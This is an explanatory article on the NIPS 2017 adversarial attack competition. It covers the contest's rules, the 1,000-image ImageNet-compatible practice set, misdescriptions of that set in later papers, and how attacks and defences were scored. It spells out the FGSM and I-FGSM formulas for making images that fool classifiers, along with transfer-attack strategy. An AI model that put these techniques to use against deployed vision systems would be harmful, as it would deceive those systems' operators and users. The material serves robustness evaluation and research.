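# The NIPS 2017 adversarial attack competition and its 1,000-image benchmark

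## What was the competition, and what do its terms mean?

The NIPS 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences was a contest between two kinds of program. Some altered photographs so that image classifiers would mislabel them, and others tried to label the altered photographs correctly. Google Brain, then one of Google's main groups for neural network research, ran it for the 2017 meeting of NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Researchers still compare attacks on the 1,000 practice images that entrants received. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used them in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred attacks.

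According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), a report by the organisers and several leading teams, Google Brain announced the contest in May 2017, launched it at the beginning of July and closed it on 1 October. The front end was Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests. Entrants could test their programs in three optional development rounds, on 1 August, 1 September and 15 September, but only the final round counted. There was no prize money. According to NeurIPS's *NIPS 2017 Competition Track* (2017), the best entrants could expect an invitation to give a talk or show a poster at the conference.

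The contest had three tracks. In the first, entrants submitted programs that altered images to make a classifier give any wrong label (an untargeted attack, which the organisers called "non-targeted"). In the second, the programs had to make the classifier give a wrong label chosen in advance (a targeted attack). The third track was for defences, which were classifiers built to label altered images correctly. The organisers ran all the attacks against all the defences on another set of images that they had kept secret.

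### Why a contest?

An ordinary classifier is easy to evaluate. A researcher counts its errors on labelled images set aside for testing, assuming that future images will resemble them. That assumption fails when somebody chooses inputs to cause errors. Kurakin and colleagues point out that a defence may do well against a suite of attacks its author has prepared, then fail against a new one that works in a way the author did not anticipate.

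In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, a blog post published in the weeks between the competition's announcement and launch, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) explain why testing cannot show that a model is secure. A test that finds *n* failures shows that at least *n* inputs fool the model, but security requires assurance that at most *n* do. A good test result is also ambiguous, because the defence may be strong or the researcher may have programmed the attack badly. Likewise, when a new attack beats its author's own copy of a defence, the attack may be strong or the copy may be faulty. Goodfellow and Papernot offered a software library, CleverHans, which addresses bad programming by providing reference versions of the common attacks and defences, but it does not help against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

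In a contest, the people who attack a defence gain by breaking it. The organisers called this a "useful intermediate form of evaluation", less conclusive than a proof but closer to a real attack than a test by the defence's own author. They seem to have been right to worry about such self-tests. In *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that measures whether language models can break published defences, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

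Attackers in the contest had to write their programs without access to the defences they would meet. Kurakin and colleagues acknowledge that defences which clean up an image before classifying it have failed against attackers who knew about them, and a defence of this kind won the defence track. A high score in the contest is therefore evidence that a defence resists attackers who haven't seen it, but hardly evidence that it would resist an attacker who has studied it.

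### Adversarial examples, surrogates and victims

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term, noted that the field had no standard definition and that usage had shifted over time; he preferred a definition based on the attacker's intention. Definitions differ on whether the attempt must also succeed. Wang and colleagues define an adversarial example as a sample that misleads the model, whereas the competition's organisers also used the term for failed attempts. Computing a success rate requires the organisers' usage, because if failed attempts were excluded, the rate would always be 100%.

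The distinction between untargeted and targeted attacks matters a good deal on ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs whose 1,000 categories the contest used, because some of those categories are very similar. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) observed that an attack that only has to make a classifier wrong may produce uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. An untargeted attack gets full credit for such a mistake, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the target class, a label chosen in advance.

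Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access has the model itself, including its architecture and all its trained parameters, and can calculate how changing any pixel affects the output. An attacker with black-box access lacks this knowledge. Some black-box settings still let the attacker send the model images and use its answers to improve the attack, but the contest did not allow this.

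In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial example on a classifier they have full access to (the surrogate model), then tries it on the model they want to fool (the victim model). *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) specifies that in a pure transfer attack, the attacker sends no queries to the victim model while making the image. The method works because different classifiers often make the same mistakes. Kurakin and colleagues put the share of adversarial examples that carry over from one model to another at anything from a few per cent to almost 100%, depending on the two models, the data and other factors.

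In the original papers, many authors call the surrogate the "source model" and the victim the "target model", so "target" can refer to either the victim model or the target class in a targeted attack.

### The perturbation limit

An attacker who could change an image without restriction would just replace it with a picture of something else. The contest therefore set a perturbation limit, written ε (epsilon). A digital colour image stores three numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue, and each number is a whole number from 0 to 255. Preferred Networks, the company whose team came fourth in the untargeted track, explains the rule in these terms: an attack may change each of the three values of each pixel by up to ε and no further. If x is the source image (the unaltered one) and x′ the adversarial example, the condition is

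max over all i of |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

where i runs over all the values in the image. Mathematicians call the quantity on the left the L-infinity norm, or max norm, of the change. Most programs rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, which is why papers write the limit as a fraction. A limit of 16/255 means 16 of the original 255 steps.

The rule limits how much each value may change, but not how many values may change. A competition image is 299 by 299 pixels, so it contains 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, and an attack may change all of them at once. In most experiments in their 2016 paper, Kurakin and colleagues used limits of 16 or less, reasoning that people see such changes as slight noise, if at all.

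In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products, to explain why slight noise can fool a classifier. Suppose there are n values and the weights have average size m. If an attacker raises every value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε, every change pushes the sum the same way, and the total shift is ε·m·n. With ε = 16/255 and n = 268,203, this is about 16,800 times m. Random noise of the same strength shifts the sum far less because its effects mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same size, the typical shift is ε·m·√n, or about 32 times m. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

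### FGSM and I-FGSM, step by step

The trick is called the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It uses a loss function J(x, y), which measures how badly the model does on image x when the right label is y. For the usual classifiers, J is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y, so a high loss means the model gives the right label a low probability. The untargeted attack works as follows.

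1. Run the source image through the surrogate and compute the loss for the true label.
2. Work backwards through the network to find the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This gives one number for each pixel value, which tells how fast the loss would rise if that value rose a little.
3. Throw away the size of each number and keep its sign.
4. Move every pixel value by the full ε in the direction of its sign.

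In a formula,

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

where ∇ₓJ stands for the gradient. It may look wasteful to discard the sizes. But for small changes the loss rises by roughly the sum of each change multiplied by its gradient, and under a limit on each separate value that sum is largest when every value goes as far as it may in the helpful direction.

If a pixel's red value is 120 and ε = 16/255, a positive gradient of any size raises the value by 16 to 136, and a negative gradient lowers it to 104. On a scale from 0 to 1, where ε is about 0.063, the increase is from about 0.471 to 0.533. A value of 250 with a positive gradient would become 266, so the program reduces it to 255, the largest value the image can store.

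FGSM consults the gradient only once, at the source image, and then takes one large leap. The gradient may well point elsewhere by the time the image has moved that far. The iterative version, I-FGSM (also called the basic iterative method), takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip{ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) }

Here α is the step size, t is the step number, and Clip replaces any out-of-range pixel value with the nearest value that is within ε of the source image's and between 0 and 255 (or 0 and 1).

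Kurakin and colleagues, who introduced I-FGSM in 2016, used steps of one pixel level and, for ε = 16, took twenty of them. If the gradient at our red value stays positive, the value climbs from 120 to 136 in sixteen steps, and clipping keeps it there for the last four. A common setting today is ten steps of 1.6/255, which add up to exactly 16/255, so the value reaches 136 only if the gradient is positive at every step. If it is positive at seven steps and negative at three, the value ends at 120 + (7 − 3) × 1.6 = 126.4, which rounds to 126 in an ordinary image file. I-FGSM therefore often changes a value by less than ε, and later steps can correct earlier ones.

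For a targeted attack, two things change in the formula. The target class takes the place of the true label, and a minus sign takes the place of the plus, since the attacker now wants the loss for that label to fall:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{ xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y_target)) }

Kurakin and colleagues report that, with enough steps, an iterative targeted attack almost always makes the model that supplied the gradients predict the target class. Getting a different model to predict that class is much harder.

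### The attack success rate

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of adversarial examples that achieve the attack's aim on a given victim. For N adversarial examples and a victim f, the untargeted rate is

success rate = (1/N) · Σᵢ [f(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

where the square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. For a targeted attack the statement becomes f(x′ᵢ) = tᵢ, with tᵢ the target class of image i. If 177 out of 1,000 altered images receive a wrong label, the untargeted rate is 17.7%.

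Wang and colleagues ran both basic attacks on the 1,000 competition images, using ResNet-50, a common image classifier, as the surrogate and a limit of 16/255. They then tested the resulting images on several victim models. Four columns of their results are enough to show the difficulty. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks, like ResNet-50, while ViT is a vision transformer, a newer type of model.

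| Untargeted attack | ResNet-50 (the surrogate itself) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |

I-FGSM almost always succeeds against its own surrogate, while FGSM succeeds about half the time, but FGSM is the better attack against the other three models. The team that won both attack tracks suggested in the organisers' report that many small greedy steps "overfit" the surrogate, so the alteration exploits peculiarities that other models do not share.

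I-FGSM's success rate depends on the victim. In one experiment, with the same source images and the same limit, it was 99.6% against one victim and 7.5% against another. Authors also differ on which images they count, and a targeted rate depends on which classes the attacker must target. Settings can vary even within one paper, as when Wang and colleagues allow ten steps for an untargeted attack and 300 for a targeted one. Readers can learn very little about an attack's strength from a success rate unless they also know the images, target classes, victims and settings.

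## What is in the dataset, and is it a subset of ImageNet?

The competition images share ImageNet's classes but are different photographs, so the dataset is not a subset of ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues, who assembled the images, write that they collected ones that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with a classifier trained on ImageNet, and checked the labels by hand. They described the images as "ImageNet-compatible", meaning that a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories can classify them as they are. Later papers use the phrase as the set's name.

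The organisers had three requirements for their data. The dataset had to be large enough, and the problem hard enough, to make the contest interesting. The problem also had to be well known, so that entrants could start from existing classifiers and spend their time on attack and defence. Finally, the images had to be new, because entrants might otherwise fit their programs to images they already had. Since a well-known problem usually comes with well-known images, the organisers met the last two requirements by using new photographs with ImageNet's labels.

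Kurakin and colleagues made two sets. The DEV set contains the 1,000 images they released for practice and also used to score the three development rounds. The FINAL set contains the 5,000 secret images they used for the final scores. Entrants had three months to fit their programs to the DEV images, so only the FINAL set was still new to them when the organisers chose the winners. It is unclear from the organisers' report whether they later published the FINAL set. The 1,000 images in later papers are the DEV set, which is now about as well known as the data the organisers wanted to avoid.

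### Files, labels and a numbering trap

Every image is a colour PNG file of 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of Inception-v3. Entrants got the images through a development toolkit in the repository of CleverHans, Goodfellow and Papernot's software library. One entrant's published code, *pytorch nips2017 adversarial*, still links there. The toolkit contained a table of the images and a script that downloaded them. The table lists each image's identifier, true label, target class, source and licence. Anyone can use the source entries to trace a photograph to its origin, which is useful when authors disagree about where the images came from.

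Kaggle also hosted a copy of the dataset. Kaggle's chief technology officer wrote a short starter program for entrants, *Getting Started with the NIPS 2017 Adversarial Learning Challenges* (Hamner, 2017), and a Chinese translation of it survives with its output. The program loads the images, reads the columns for true label and target class, and runs Inception-v3 on the first sixteen images before and after an attack.

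Hamner's code gives the classifier 1,001 outputs, one more than ImageNet has classes. Google's version of Inception-v3 reserves 0 for "background" and numbers the real classes from 1 to 1,000, and the labels in the table follow that numbering. Many other classifiers number the classes from 0 to 999, so a researcher using one of them must first subtract 1 from every label. Otherwise, nearly all the unaltered images appear to be misclassified, and an untargeted attack that changes nothing appears to succeed.

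### Does every image have a different label?

*Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023), a paper on targeted transfer attacks, describes the dataset as 1,000 images with "1,000 unique class labels". If that were right, each ImageNet class would occur exactly once. Kurakin and colleagues do not claim this, and they do not report how many classes occur.

Hamner's output is evidence against the claim. Two of the sixteen images in his first batch have the same true label, a small butterfly, and 1,000 images with one repeated label can cover at most 999 classes.

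However, the printed list looks garbled, and a sceptic might blame the translator for the repeat. From the fourth image to the twelfth, the attack's labels make little sense beside the true ones. A ballplayer is labelled "ostrich", and the ostrich after it is labelled "sundial". Shifting the attack's labels by one place makes the ballplayer a "basketball" and leaves the ostrich an "ostrich", which is far more believable. The two lists line up again from the thirteenth image on.

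Hamner's code could explain the disorder in the list. It finds the names of the true labels by merging two tables with pandas, and older versions of that software library could place rows with equal labels next to each other. If the second butterfly was really the twelfth image, the merge would have moved its name forward to fourth place and pushed the names in between back by one, which matches the output. The disorder is therefore evidence that the label was repeated, since a batch without repeats would have come out in the right order.

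The set almost certainly does not have one image per class, then, although sixteen images cannot tell us how many classes are missing. For a sense of scale, suppose that somebody drew 1,000 labels at random, with an equal chance for each class. The expected number of different classes would be

1,000 × (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 632.

Nothing shows that the organisers drew their images in this way, so the true figure may be well above or below 632. Counting the distinct labels in the true-label column would give the exact number.

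### How did the organisers choose the target classes?

Kurakin and colleagues describe each image's target class only as "the chosen target label". They do not say whether they drew the targets at random or whether they excluded classes similar to the true one.

Hamner's output shows sixteen target classes, all different. Outside the disordered stretch of the list, the panda has meat loaf as its target, the gondola a wing, the grand piano a mailbox, the geyser a pug, the library a safety pin and the jay an echidna. These targets were clearly not chosen to resemble the true classes. They look like random draws from the whole list of classes, but someone could also have chosen dissimilar classes deliberately, and six pairs are too few to tell which happened. The selection method affects how hard the supplied targets are to reach.

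### The second thousand

The most persistent mistake about the DEV set is the belief that its images come from ImageNet. In *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026) test a new attack on what they call the ImageNet-compatible dataset from the NIPS 2017 challenge, which they say consists of "1,000 images from the ILSVRC 2012 dataset". ILSVRC was the annual image recognition contest built on ImageNet, and most ImageNet classifiers are trained on data from the 2012 edition.

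This contradicts the people who made the set. Kurakin and colleagues listed previously unused images as a requirement and explained how they met it, whereas Liang and colleagues give no evidence for their version. The organisers do not explain, however, how they made sure that an image had never been in a public dataset. ImageNet's photographs also came from the web, so a few could have been included by accident, but that would not make the DEV set a sample of ILSVRC.

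The mistake is understandable because a second set of 1,000 images is closely tied to the competition. The team that won both attack tracks described its method the following year in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2018). For the experiments in that paper, the team used 1,000 images from the ILSVRC 2012 validation set instead of the DEV set. They took one image from each class, choosing only images that all seven models in the study classified correctly.

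The page for the team's published code, *Non-Targeted-Adversarial-Attacks*, describes the program as the winning entry in the competition. It offers a download of 1,000 images from the ImageNet validation set and says that the official competition dataset can be used instead. The two datasets are different but easy to confuse. The page says that "most" of the images are correctly classified, while the paper says that all of them are, probably because the page refers to the eight models of the competition entry and the paper to its own seven.

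| | DEV set | Validation sample of Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | New, collected for the contest | From the ILSVRC 2012 validation set |
| Labels | From a classifier, then checked by hand | ImageNet's own |
| Images per class | Uneven, with at least one class repeated | One |
| Selection by models | The classifier that proposed the labels | Seven models, all of which had to be right |
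| Target classes | One for each image | None |

Two of the mistaken descriptions above, "From the ILSVRC 2012 dataset" and "1,000 unique class labels", are false of the DEV set but true of the validation sample in this table. Liang and colleagues cite the paper by Dong and colleagues as the first precedent for their choice of dataset. Liang and colleagues may well have used the DEV set and misdescribed it, since their images are 299 by 299 pixels and they call the dataset by its usual name. Weng and colleagues link to the toolkit's dataset page in a footnote, so they probably used the DEV set too. Their error may also have a simpler explanation, that they confused the number of classes in ImageNet with the number that occur in the DEV set.

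A record on IEEE DataPort, a repository for research data, adds to the confusion by listing the DEV set under Hamner, *NIPS 2017*, with "ImageNet-NIPS" in brackets. Readers who find the images under that name are likely to assume that they are part of ImageNet. The record also wrongly places Hamner, who worked for Kaggle, at Google Brain, and it contains no image files.

Dong and his team-mates did use ImageNet's own photographs to train their winning defence. They took 20,000 images from ImageNet's training set, twenty for each class, and altered them with various attacks.

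A wrong description of the dataset can lead people to repeat an experiment incorrectly. A reader who believes that the images are "1,000 images from ILSVRC 2012" may draw a new thousand from the validation set. These will be different photographs with a different distribution of classes, and the reader will have to make up target classes for them. A table may then list the resulting success rate beside the published one, even though the two are not comparable.

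### What labelling by classifier does to the images

A classifier proposed the labels for the DEV set, and people then checked them. This saves a lot of work, because confirming that a picture shows a geyser is much quicker than finding the right name among a thousand. It also affects which pictures are included.

Suppose the organisers started with 10,000 photographs and their classifier, A, labelled 7,800 of them correctly. If the human checkers discarded the rest, A would score 100% on the surviving set, although its accuracy on the original photographs was only 78%. The score of another classifier, B, could rise too. If B also labelled 7,800 of the original photographs correctly, and A was right on 7,000 of those, B would score 7,000 out of 7,800, or about 90%, on the surviving set. Two classifiers trained on the same data tend to misclassify the same photographs, so filtering with one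 removes many of the photographs that the other would get wrong.

These numbers are invented. The size of the effect in the real DEV set depends on whether Kurakin and colleagues discarded mislabelled images or corrected the labels and kept the images. They do not say which they did, and they do not name the labelling classifier. If they corrected the labels, hard images would stay in the set.

The limited evidence suggests that the images are easy to classify, as one would expect. In Hamner's output, Inception-v3 gives the true label for all sixteen unaltered images. It is right about 78% of the time on ImageNet's validation images, and at that rate it would label all of them correctly in about one batch of sixteen in fifty (0.78¹⁶ ≈ 0.019). However, sixteen images is a small sample.

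Photographs chosen because one model classifies them easily can also be easy for very different models. For *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing whether people notice that an attacker has altered an image, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) selected photographs from ImageNet's validation set that one version of ResNet-50, trained to resist attacks, classified correctly with the highest confidence. Four other models, three of them vision transformers, classified between 98.6% and 99.2% of these photographs correctly. This filter was stricter than the competition organisers' because it required high confidence, and Fazlija and colleagues had also removed ambiguous pictures beforehand.

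Easy images are useful in an attack benchmark because the victim model misclassifies fewer of them before any attack, and an untargeted attack can't be tested on an image that is already misclassified. But success rates on easy images may be a poor guide to how well an attack works on photographs that the victim was unsure about even when unaltered.

Checking that a proposed label fits an image also doesn't rule out other labels that fit. Fazlija and colleagues found this problem in ImageNet's own validation set, using a later reassessment of the labels. They removed every image that showed no ImageNet object or more than one, which left 39,394 of the 50,000 images. Their examples of images with two objects include a ski slope with an alp behind it and a teddy bear in a cradle. If an attack changes the classifier's answer from "teddy bear" to "cradle" on such an image, the new answer is also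 correct, but the attack is counted as a success.

ImageNet also has one class for "sunglass" and another for "sunglasses", and after the clean-up both had fewer than five images left. The DEV set uses the same classes, so its labels can overlap in the same way. Kurakin and colleagues do not mention a rule for pictures with several objects. A human check would catch a plainly wrong label, but it would not show when a second label fit the picture equally well.

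### Are the images good enough?

Fazlija and colleagues considered the DEV set for their framework but rejected it for three reasons. They correctly describe it as resembling ImageNet. The researchers study unrestricted attacks, which have no perturbation limit and may, for instance, recolour a wall or a jacket. Without such a limit, only human judges can say whether the change is noticeable. In their experiments, 346 participants each rated fifty untouched photographs and fifty altered ones on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). An attack passes if the average ratings of the untouched and altered photographs differ by no more than 0.2.

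Their first complaint is that several DEV images already look modified. They show four: one with a bluish-green filter, one with an artificial background, one in shades of grey with a shadow, and one with a watermark and a red border. This is a serious flaw in a study of human perception, because participants will give low ratings to both a watermarked photograph and its altered copy, which shrinks the gap between the two and makes the attack seem subtler than it is. Participants were suspicious even of the untouched photographs in the study, which had an average rating of only 0.87 after a careful clean-up.

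The complaint about watermarks matters much less for the usual transfer experiment, where the researcher counts labels and a watermark that leaves the label correct does no obvious damage. ImageNet also has this problem, as Fazlija and colleagues' own work shows. They looked at the images in each class that were easiest for their model, hoping to keep three per class. They could use the top three unchanged in only 447 of the 1,000 classes. In the others they had to crop images, or replace them because of watermarks, coloured borders, filters and similar flaws, and they ended up with 2,966 images. They do not say how many DEV images have such flaws, so we can't tell whether the DEV set is better or worse than ImageNet. A researcher who replaces the DEV set with a random sample of ImageNet to avoid watermarks has probably gained nothing.

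The second reason is that the victim model should classify the original images correctly and with ease, since otherwise some attacks succeed with little or no effort. This matters for every untargeted success rate, but the DEV set does not guarantee it. Its labelling procedure favours images that one classifier got right, whereas researchers now test on dozens of victims. They can simply run each victim on the unaltered images and exclude those it gets wrong, although the success rates for different victims then cover different images. Fazlija and colleagues avoided the problem by building their dataset around a single victim model and including the model's name in the dataset's name. Strictly speaking, a researcher with another victim would need to build another set. The DEV set is useful because it is fixed, but no fixed set of images can suit every victim perfectly.

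Their last objection is that all the images are the same size. Real photographs come in many shapes, and Fazlija and colleagues kept the original dimensions of theirs except where they had to crop. The competition's organisers had a good reason to use one size, because hundreds of programs by different teams had to read one another's images. Most classifiers shrink or crop their input to a fixed size anyway. Even in the SCOOTER experiments, one of the six attacks worked on images resized to 224 by 224 pixels, and another produced images of 256 by 256. Uniform size is therefore a weak reason to reject the DEV set for comparing attacks on classifiers, though not every model takes 299-pixel images, and resizing them can itself affect an attack.

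## How were attacks and defences run and scored?

In both the development rounds and the final round, the organisers, Kurakin and colleagues, ran every attack first, then used every defence to label the resulting images. The final round had 5,000 images, 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018), the proposal for a follow-up contest, reports 153, 107 and 187 people in the three tracks.

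### From source image to label

The organisers split the images into batches of 100, which made fifty batches in the final round. For each batch they drew a perturbation limit at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255, and every attack had the same limit on a given batch. Each limit should have applied to roughly 1,250 of the 5,000 final-round images. A competition score therefore mixes four levels of difficulty and cannot be compared with a success rate measured at 16/255 alone.

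Entrants did not know that the limit would take only four values. *CAAD 2018* (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, 2018), an account of a later contest with nearly the same rules, reports that the limit could be any whole number from 4 to 16. Preferred Networks therefore trained its attack for all thirteen values.

An attack program received the images and the perturbation limit, and a targeted attack also received the target classes. Neither kind received the true labels, which FGSM and related attacks normally use to compute the loss. Sangxia Huang, one of the leading entrants, instead used the label that an ordinary classifier gave to the source image. If that label is wrong, the attack moves the image away from a wrong class and possibly towards the right one.

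Each program had 500 seconds per batch, or five seconds per image. Sharma and colleagues add that the machine had one Nvidia K80 GPU and 24 GB of memory, and that startup time counted towards the limit. These limits constrained the attacks considerably. In the notes *Kaggle NIPS Competitions 2017*, toshi-k, who came fifth in the untargeted track, reports stopping at fifteen steps to finish in time, and expects that more steps or more surrogates would have made the attack stronger.

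The rule limited running time but not preparation. Preferred Networks used 128 graphics processors to train a neural network that turns a photograph into an adversarial example in a single pass. Its program took a median of 76 seconds per batch, while the other four attacks in the untargeted top five took between 421 and 497. The 2018 contest that Sharma and colleagues describe allowed only one second per image, on a faster processor, so they had to cut the winning 2017 attack from ten steps to seven. A different time limit in 2017 might well have favoured different methods.

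After an attack finished a batch, the organisers clipped its images to the limit. Exceeding the limit therefore gave an attack no advantage, but did not disqualify it.

The defences ran last. An attack's images did not depend on which defence would receive them, so the organisers needed to run each attack only once per batch, for at most 156 × 50 = 7,800 runs. But every defence had to label the output of every attack, for up to 107 × 156 × 50 = 834,600 runs. The organisers spread the work over 100 virtual machines. At 51 seconds per run, the median for the winning defence, the machines would need about five days. If every defence used the full 500 seconds allowed, they would need 48 days.

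Each batch of a hundred images came from a single attack, so a defence could look for signs of that attack across the whole batch before labelling any image. The defence entered by toshi-k used statistics of the whole batch to switch between two methods. A classifier that receives one photograph at a time could not do this. The approach doesn't seem to have been decisive, since the defence came 23rd.

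### The scoring formulas

An attack earned one point each time it achieved its aim on one image against one defence. A defence earned one point for each altered image that it labelled correctly. Kurakin and colleagues then divided the points by the number of attempts, so that every score lies between 0 and 1. For an untargeted attack a,

score(a) = 1/(|D|·N) · Σ_d Σₖ [d(a(Iₖ)) ≠ yₖ]

For a targeted attack,

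score(a) = 1/(|D|·N) · Σ_d Σₖ [d(a(Iₖ, tₖ)) = tₖ]

For a defence d,

score(d) = 1/(|A|·N) · Σ_a Σₖ [d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ]

Here N is the number of images, and Iₖ is the k-th source image, with true label yₖ and target class tₖ. The sum over k runs from 1 to N. D is the set of defences that count towards the attacks' scores, |D| is their number, and the sum over d covers all of them. A and |A| are the corresponding set and number of attacks. Attack a turns Iₖ into the image a(Iₖ), also using tₖ if the attack is targeted, and defence d gives that image the label d(a(Iₖ)). The square brackets mean the same as in the attack success rate.

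The set A contains both targeted and non-targeted attacks, so a targeted attack could lower the defences' scores without raising its own. For example, if an attack is meant to make a defence label a panda as meat loaf, and the defence labels it "pug", the defence gets no point because the label is wrong, and the attack gets none because the label is not the target class.

After the competition the organisers also computed worst-case scores, which played no part in the ranking. For a defence and an untargeted attack respectively, these are

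worst(d) = 1/N · min_a Σₖ [d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ]

worst(a) = 1/N · min_d Σₖ [d(a(Iₖ)) ≠ yₖ]

The first minimum runs over all attacks in A and the second over all defences in D. A defence's worst-case score is therefore its lowest accuracy against any attack, and an attack's worst-case score is its lowest success rate against any defence. The same score can be calculated for targeted attacks, but it was uninformative because every targeted attack scored 0.

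### Crashes and timeouts

The organisers' system stopped any program that had not finished a batch after 500 seconds and gave it the next batch. An attack got no point for an image it failed to produce, and a defence got none for an image it failed to label.

An attack should not earn a point because a defence crashed, nor should a defence get credit for an attack that produced no image. Kurakin and colleagues therefore removed from D every defence that failed on any input, and from A every attack that did. The removed programs still received scores.

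An attack that exceeded the time limit on one batch in fifty lost at most 2% of its possible points, but it was excluded entirely from the defences' scores. Slow attacks were most at risk of exclusion. One of the five best untargeted attacks had a median time of 497 seconds per batch, so about half its batches took at least that long. The organisers' report does not name the excluded attacks. If any of them were strong, excluding them raised the defences' scores.

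### How many attempts are behind a score?

The number of programs that survived the rule does not appear in the published tables, but one can work it out, because the tables give both the points and the final score. The best untargeted attack earned 410,363 points and a score of 0.781644. Dividing one by the other gives the number of attempts:

410,363 / 0.781644 ≈ 525,000 = 105 × 5,000

With 5,000 images, D must have contained 105 defences, two fewer than entrants submitted. The best targeted attack leads to the same number, since 211,161 / 0.402211 is also about 525,000. For the best defence,

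691,044 / 0.953164 ≈ 725,000 = 145 × 5,000

so A contained 145 attacks, eleven fewer than the 91 + 65 = 156 submissions. (If the organisers' own sample programs, which appear in the ranking, were among the 105 and the 145, then more than two and eleven entries dropped out.)

In the same report, the second-placed defence team writes that it faced 156 attacks. This conflicts with its row in the table, where 669,555 points at a score of 0.923524 again imply 725,000 attempts. The team probably got that number by adding up the submissions.

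An attacker could score up to 5,000 points against each defence in D. Only 2,514 points separated the top two untargeted attacks, so adding one more defence could have reversed their order if the runner-up had done much better against it.

### When the average and the worst case disagree

In this invented example, two untargeted attacks, P and Q, are run against three defences, R, S and T, on 100 images. The first two rows of the table show how many images each defence misclassifies, followed by the attacks' scores. The last two rows show the defences' scores.

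| | R | S | T | Attack's score | Attack's worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack P | 90 | 80 | 10 | 60% | 10% |
| Attack Q | 40 | 60 | 50 | 50% | 40% |
| Defence's score | 35% | 30% | 70% | | |
| Defence's worst-case score | 10% | 20% | 50% | | |

Attack P has the higher average score because it is very effective against defences R and S, although T stops it almost completely. Attack Q is mediocre against all three but has the better worst case. Someone who expected to face one of these defences at random would choose P, while someone who needed a decent result against any of them would choose Q.

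The defences show a similar reversal. R has a better average than S, but against P, R gets only 10 labels correct and S gets 20. The official ranking used the average, but the worst case surely matters more to a defender, since a real attacker who knows which attack works best will use that one rather than a random entry from the contest.

### A score depends on who else entered

If someone submits a copy of T as a fourth defence, P's score falls to (90 + 80 + 10 + 10)/4 = 47.5% while Q's stays at 50%, so Q takes first place although neither attack has changed. The worst-case scores stay the same because a copy cannot introduce a new minimum.

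Some defences in 2017 may have been near-copies of one another. Sharma and colleagues note that many used the same publicly released network, a version of Inception-ResNet-v2 that its makers had trained on adversarial examples. An attack that did well against this network could score points against all of them.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, cite the competition among the developments that have complicated evaluation in machine learning, and study this weakness of averages. In their example, program A nearly always beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors, so all three have the same average. Adding a second copy of C gives B the highest average, because B beats both copies, and A the lowest, because A loses to both.

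Their remedy, Nash averaging, gives the opponents unequal weights. In the setting of the competition, one would imagine a game in which one player chooses a mixture of attacks and the other a mixture of defences, each trying to do as well as possible against the other's best reply. The defence player's mixture supplies the weights for scoring the attacks. In the invented table, this player would put a weight of 4/9 on R, 5/9 on T and nothing on S. Both attacks then score 45.6%:

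P: 90 × 4/9 + 10 × 5/9 ≈ 45.6
Q: 40 × 4/9 + 50 × 5/9 ≈ 45.6

If the copy of T enters, the two share T's weight of 5/9 and the tie remains. *Deviation Ratings* (2025), a paper on a newer rating method, calls this property clone invariance. Balduzzi and colleagues concede that the weights still depend on which programs are in the data, so their method protects a ranking against duplicates but not against the absence of an important kind of defence. The method also prevents users from choosing the weights themselves, though they may have good reasons to care about S.

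Reweighting changed the order in at least one analysis of the real results. Preferred Networks reports that a participant ranked the entries with a method similar to PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them, and that the company's own attack, officially fourth, came first. The company takes this as a sign that its attack was especially effective against the best defences. That is plausible, but the company's account does not include the participant's formula.

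### No queries, but good guesses

NeurIPS announced that attacks would have to fool a "generally unknown" classifier. Attacks could not query this classifier, because the organisers ran each program in an isolated container and started the defences only after the attacks had finished. Entrants could learn something from the results of the three development rounds, but far less than a program could learn from thousands of queries.

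Attackers could also guess which models the defenders would use. According to Sharma and colleagues, the winning team chose its surrogates mainly by how likely the defenders were to use them. One surrogate was the released Inception-ResNet-v2 network. The second-placed defence used the same network, but randomly resized and padded each image first. The attacker therefore already had the gradients of the network inside this defence and lacked only the random step. As a result, an attack's score in the competition combines transfer to unfamiliar models with something closer to white-box access, and the published averages do not separate the two.

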